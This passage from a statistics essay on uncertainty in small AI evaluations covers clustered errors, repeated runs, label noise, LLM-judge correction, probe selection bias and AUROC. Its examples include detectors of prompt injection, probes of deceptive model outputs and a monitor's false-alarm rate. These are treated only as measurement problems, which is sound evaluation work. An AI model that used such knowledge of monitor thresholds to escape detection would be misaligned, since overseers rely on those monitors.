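The other is the covariance between the estimate and its standard error. For independent items, the standard error is a known function of p, and differentiating it gives the answer. A cluster-robust standard error comes from the group deviations, R_g, and has no such function. On the accuracy scale, with equal groups, the leading term of the Wald statistic's mean works out as

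−γ / (2√G)

where γ is the skewness of R_g. If every item is its own group, this is the same shift as before, (2p − 1)/(2√(np(1 − p))). With 60 prompts at 90% accuracy, and group accuracies that follow a beta distribution as in the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, the shift is about 0.15 standard errors, compared with 0.08 for 300 independent pairs. The researcher would have to estimate γ from the groups, and an estimate of skewness from five or ten groups is close to worthless.

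With few groups, though, the larger problem is the unreliable standard error. The adjustment can help with this too, because it rescales the statistic as well as shifting it. Suppose the group accuracies follow a normal distribution and each group counts as one observation. Applying the general formula to the mean and variance of that distribution gives

t* = t · [1 − 5/(4G)]

This table shows the coverage of the resulting 95% intervals, calculated from the t distribution.

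| Groups | Uncorrected clustered error, 1.96 | The same with the location adjustment | Factor G/(G − 1) and t quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.6% | 92.0% | 95% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 95% |
| 30 | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95% |
| 60 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95% |

The location adjustment closes most of the gap, but the standard remedy is simpler and closes all of it. The comparison favours the standard remedy because that remedy is exact for normal data, but group accuracies near 100% are far from normal. Still, the comparison gives an evaluator little reason to prefer the location adjustment for a single grouped accuracy. The adjustment might be more useful in a regression with several nuisance parameters and skewed groups.

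There appears to be no published trial of the location-adjusted statistic with a cluster-robust variance. The closest work found is *Small sample corrections for Wald tests in Latent Variable Models* (2020), which applies small-sample corrections to a cluster-robust variance. It corrects the standard error but not the mean of the statistic. It also approximates the degrees of freedom with those for the ordinary standard error, which could be far too high when there are few groups.

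A researcher could easily compare the adjusted interval with Anglin's version of the Wilson interval by simulating grouped right-or-wrong data with 5 to 60 groups, several accuracies, and both weak and strong correlations.

### What repeated runs can buy

A language model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators often run each item several times. For N problems with R runs each, the variance of the average score is

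(σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

where σ_b² is the variance of the problems' success probabilities and μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term. Even endless repetition leaves σ_b²/N, the uncertainty from having tested these problems and not others.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most from run to run.

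Treating the 495 runs as independent items would suggest a much larger gain. In simulations based on three of the models, the Wilson interval computed from all 495 runs covered the accuracy on new problems of the same kind only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals from resampling whole problems covered it 94% to 95% of the time. For the accuracy on these 99 problems alone, the Wilson interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because it treated differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

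The possible gain depends on how much the results vary between runs. Zhou and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studied language models that graded responses to 29 questions, and 45% of the variance in their scores came from differences between repeated gradings of the same response. With that share, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by about 26%. In an idealised example of Miller's, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would narrow the interval by 42%.

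Lowering the temperature to remove variation between runs can increase the variance between questions. In the same example, if the model always gave its most likely answer, every success probability would become 0 or 1. That variance would triple, and more runs could not reduce it.

Reward models and probes usually return the same score each time they process the same text, so scoring a fixed set of texts again adds no information. Repeated runs can help only if a language model writes new responses for each run, and even then the runs of one prompt form a group.

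Repeated runs are still useful for separating the two sources of variance, which a single run per problem can't do. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. More runs can be worthwhile if new problems are expensive. By their estimates, five runs per problem is best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one run. Expert-written items can easily cost more, but the limit on what more runs can achieve stays the same.

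## Wrong labels, probes chosen on the test set, and scores that are not proportions

Wrong labels and selection on the test set move the centre of an interval away from the right value, whereas related items make the interval too narrow but leave it centred near that value. The location adjustment can't correct the shift, because it is computed from the estimate and its standard error, and both describe the accuracy as measured. Collecting more data of the same kind only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

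### Random label errors

Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 95%, but 8% of the test pairs have the worse response labelled as the better one. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the label errors are random, its measured accuracy will average

0.95 · 0.92 + 0.05 · 0.08 = 87.8%

With 300 pairs, the 95% interval extends about 3.7 points on either side of the estimate, so the true accuracy is usually well outside it. A Wilson interval would contain the true accuracy of 95% in fewer than one in a hundred samples.

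If the share of wrong labels, ε, is known, the correction is simple. The measured accuracy m equals p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and solving for the true accuracy gives

p = (m − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The same formula converts the endpoints of any interval. For 263 correct out of 300, the Wilson interval of 83.5% to 90.9% becomes 89.8% to 98.7%.

In practice, an evaluator has to estimate ε, for example by having experts recheck some labels. If they recheck 100 and find 8 wrong, the standard error of the corrected accuracy rises from 2.3 to 3.7 points. The 100 rechecked labels then contribute more uncertainty than the 300 test pairs.

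The formula also fails if the label errors aren't random. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is 85%, and the 8% of wrong labels all fall on pairs where the model makes the same mistake. Its measured accuracy is then 93%, and the formula would raise it further. This can happen when a language model wrote the labels, because the reward model may share its biases. In the legal test set built by Franzone and colleagues, one language model labelled every response, and a fixed rule turned those labels into preferences. Labels from other language models preserved the direction of 94.9% of the test pairs and rarely reversed it. This agreement is good evidence against random noise, but it can't show how often all the judges make the same error.

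### Correcting a language model's verdicts

Evaluators often use a language model as a judge to decide whether each answer is right. Such a judge may accept wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones, so it needs two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, q₁, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Both are estimated from a calibration set that people have also graded. The measured accuracy is q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p), so the true accuracy is

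p = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error, so a poor judge gives a very wide corrected interval.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that calibrating the judge on one system and using the same error rates for others needs justification, and that a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two systems are nearly tied. Suppose systems A and B are both 80% accurate. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from either system, but it rejects 90% of A's wrong answers and only 80% of B's, which are more convincing. The measured accuracies are 74% and 76%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 80% and 82.5%, which increases B's false lead from 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

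Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without separate error rates. The judge grades all N items and people grade a random sample of them. The corrected accuracy is

(judge's average over all N items) + (average of human grade minus judge's grade over the sample)

Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 50, people reject six answers that the judge accepted and accept one that it rejected. The correction is (1 − 6)/50, or −10 points, so the estimate falls from 80% to 70%. The margin of error grows from 2.5 points to about 10 because the correction is estimated from only 50 items.

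Newer versions give the judge's grades a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human grades that would provide the same precision:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

where N_lab is the number of human grades and ρ is the correlation between human and judge. In the example, ρ² is about 0.43 and N_eff is 84, so a thousand machine grades are worth about 34 extra human ones. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2.

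Skipping the correction is unsafe even when the judge agrees well with people, though researchers often do so in that case. Arawjo's simulations measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With right-or-wrong grades and a kappa of 0.81, tests on the raw grades still detected nonexistent differences about 37% of the time, at a nominal 5% level. On five-point ratings, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is likely because a consistent judge with a small bias produces precise scores, which make the bias look statistically significant.

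Arawjo also found this with real judges. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained human raters found no significant difference in the same essays (p = 0.47). Agreement on a sample of 30 essays per topic was a respectable 0.66. After a prediction-powered correction based on those 120 essays, the p-value was 0.31. Across 300 random samples, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

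The correction also has small-sample problems. For example, a judge might wrongly accept 10% of all items, never wrongly reject one, and have graded so many items that their sampling error is negligible. With 30 human grades, the only uncertainty is in the number of wrong acceptances among those 30 items, a binomial count with mean three. A plain Wald interval for the corrected accuracy then has coverage of 80.9%, the same as for any 90% accuracy measured on 30 items. Using a Wilson or location-adjusted interval for the judge's error rate raises coverage to 97.4%. So small-sample corrections can still help once human grades have been used to remove the bias.

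If the judge and humans agree on all 30 items, the estimated correction and its standard error are both zero, although the judge could still be wrong on up to 11% of items by the Wilson interval. Arawjo suggests adding one artificial false acceptance and one artificial false rejection, much as Agresti and Coull add successes and failures. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per system, and the accompanying software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. The human-graded items must be a random sample, and using them to improve the judge's instructions would make the judge look better than it is.

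### The best of 32 probes

Choosing a probe by its test score creates a similar bias. A researcher might train probes on 32 layers of a language model, test them all on the same 200 texts and report the best. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the highest of 32 independent scores averages about two standard errors above the true accuracy, so the reported score averages about 86%.

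A 95% Wilson interval around the winning score would contain 80% only about 56% of the time. For comparison, the location adjustment would move each end of this interval by about 0.02 points.

Real probes tend to misclassify the same texts, which reduces the bias. If the scores of every two probes have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 halves it to about three points.

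The cleanest remedy is to test the chosen probe on new texts, where its number of right answers is binomial again. With only 200 texts, the researcher could use 100 to choose and 100 to test, but the interval would be about 40% wider. Choosing by cross-validation on the training data can avoid this widening. Bajwa and Poesio use cross-validation to choose which layer to probe, so that choice doesn't bias their test results. But they also compare up to five kinds of probe, and a reader who picks the best from the test results introduces a smaller selection bias, of up to about 1.2 standard errors if the probes are equally good.

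Another remedy is a post-selection bound, which allows for every probe that could have won. The simplest version divides the 5% error rate by 32, the number of probes, which raises the normal quantile from 1.96 to 3.16. If the winner gets 172 out of 200 right, the Wilson interval widens from 80.5%–90.1% to 76.5%–92.0%. This interval is wider than necessary when the probes make similar errors. Resampling the texts and rescoring all the probes together can account for that similarity, but this method has the same problems near perfect scores as other uses of the bootstrap.

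Small tests can also rank the wrong option first. Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small language model on samples of 20 support tickets, treating results on 120 tickets as the truth. The prompt that scored highest on the sample was not the best on the 120 tickets 43% of the time.

Selection can also involve a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, study detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a language model's input. They set their own detectors' thresholds on validation data before running the stress tests. For one detector, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 over five training runs. Setting the threshold on validation data prevents bias in the test result but doesn't guarantee a stable threshold.

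Shire and Kim also tried every threshold on the stress tests themselves. No threshold gave any of their detectors both an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on harmless texts from outside sources. Searching the test data favours the detector, which strengthens their negative result. If a threshold had worked, they would have needed new data to confirm it.

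### The area under the ROC curve

Some probe papers report an AUROC instead of an accuracy. The estimate is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher. With 27 examples of each kind, there are 729 pairs, but they are far from independent because each example appears in 27 of them.

For each positive example, let V be the share of negatives that it outscores. For each negative, let W be the share of positives that outscore it. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the variance of the AUROC is approximately

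Var(V)/n₁ + Var(W)/n₀

The smaller class usually dominates this sum. If the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution and the true AUROC is 0.90, the standard error with 27 examples in each class is 0.044. Treating the 729 positive-negative pairs as independent would give 0.011. Increasing the negatives from 27 to 2,700 reduces the standard error only to 0.040.

Bajwa and Poesio report the AUROC with a 95% bootstrap interval. Their smallest test set has 27 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive example. The two examples share a question and answer, so a bootstrap for this set should resample whole scenarios.

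The bootstrap fails near an AUROC of 1 for the same reason as near an accuracy of 100%. If every positive scores higher than every negative, the same is true in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. In the exponential model, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.96 separates 27 positives from 27 negatives perfectly about 2.5% of the time, so a sensible lower limit would be near 0.96. If a single positive causes all the errors, 36% of ordinary resamples omit it and have an AUROC of 1. Arawjo's advice against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items comes from simulations of averages, but this problem affects both averages and AUROCs.

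The location adjustment could in principle be extended to the AUROC. The estimate is unbiased, so any shift in its Wald statistic comes from the link between the estimate and its standard error. When negatives are plentiful, the AUROC is the average of V over the positives, so the formula for grouped accuracies applies and gives a shift of −γ/(2√n₁), where γ is the skewness of V. In the exponential model with 27 positives and an AUROC of 0.90, the shift is about 0.24 standard errors, similar to that for 90% accuracy on 27 items. This figure comes from an assumed model, and an evaluator would need simulations with realistic probe scores before relying on it.

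Label errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a share a of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and a share b of those labelled negative are really positive. If the errors are random and A is the true AUROC, the measured one averages

½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½)

With 5% errors in each class, a perfect probe would score 0.95.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.99 for a detector that asks a language model how likely its own answer is to be true. The test sets have 100 to 334 items, and another language model labelled the responses as deceptive or not. Against human labels, that model had an F1 score of 0.916, which means about 18 labelling errors for every 100 deceptive responses it correctly identified. If the errors were random and the classes equal in size, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.92.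 The labels behind the 0.99 were therefore probably more accurate than average, or the labelling model and the detector tended to make the same mistakes. The 0.99 is also the highest of several results, so selection may have raised it.

### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

A monitor that reads millions of harmless messages must rarely raise a false alarm, so developers may ask how much it detects at a false positive rate of 1%. Answering this requires at least 100 negatives, because with 27, one false alarm gives a rate of 3.7%.

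Even a threshold set on 100 negatives controls the false positive rate only roughly. If a researcher sets the threshold at the second-highest negative score and flags anything above it, exactly one of the 100 negatives is flagged (1%). But the false positive rate on new texts averages 2% and could plausibly be from 0.2% to 5.4%. With 1,000 negatives and ten flagged, the range is 0.5% to 1.8%. An interval for the detection rate that treats the threshold as fixed ignores this uncertainty.

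Setting the threshold on separate data makes both rates ordinary proportions, so the Wilson interval works for each. Showing that the false positive rate is below 1% still takes at least 381 negatives, even with no false alarms.

Mislabelled negatives can be a bigger problem at such low rates. If a probe has a true false positive rate of 1% and detects 80% of harmful texts, but 2% of the texts labelled harmless are harmful, its measured false positive rate will be about 2.6%. More than half of the apparent false alarms would be correct detections. A researcher can check for this with little effort by reading the flagged texts.

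### A worked case: TASTE

TASTE, which tests whether language models can predict researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals, has several of these problems. Its best result, by Claude Fable 5, is 60% on 92 pairs. That is consistent with 55 correct answers, but the subgroup results that Baig and colleagues report add up to 55.5. The extra half is probably from one tie, since they give half credit when a model assigns a probability of exactly 50%.

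Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, but that depends on the half credit. Random guessing would average 46 pairs right with a standard deviation of 4.8. A score of 55 is 1.88 standard deviations above that average and 55.5 is 1.98, so only 55.5 is outside the usual 95% range.

The table shows 95% intervals for Fable 5's accuracy under different assumptions, using 55 right answers except where stated.

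| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Wald, accuracy scale | 49.8% to 69.8% |
| Wilson | 49.6% to 69.2% |
| Location-adjusted, half-count estimate | 49.5% to 69.2% |
| Wilson, without the four most common proposals (32 of 52 right) | 48.0% to 73.5% |
| Wilson, corrected for 13% random label errors | 49.4% to 76.0% |

The first three are nearly identical, as expected with 37 errors. The location adjustment adds nothing useful here.

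The pairs aren't independent, however. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them could get up to ten pairs wrong. If two pairs that share one of these proposals had a correlation of 0.3, the 92 pairs would give about as much information as 42 independent ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 56% overall but 40% on the 52 pairs without these proposals, so it must have got about three-quarters of the other 40 right.

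The labels are also uncertain. Each comes from a single researcher who reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Six researchers set the 92 labels between them, and one of the six set 38. Scores from other researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time over 85 pairs. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

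If the researchers were equally reliable and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean each was wrong about 13% of the time. Correcting for this raises Fable 5's estimated accuracy from 60% to about 63%. The true error rate is probably lower, since the labels had to pass a confidence filter and the scores used to check them didn't. Random label errors can't explain a score above chance, because a guesser scores 50% however bad the labels are.

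Selection can explain Fable 5's high score. It was the best of 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score 59.6% on average. The 19 scores have a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly the 5.2 expected from guessing. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. But the difference is only 11 pairs, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the results at the two settings differed on no more than about 31 pairs.

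The comparison with human researchers is also uncertain. Four proposals originally appeared in so many pairs that Baig and colleagues had to drop some of those pairs. If they had chosen which to drop at random, human agreement could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, human agreement was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, so the gap fell from 17 points to 8.
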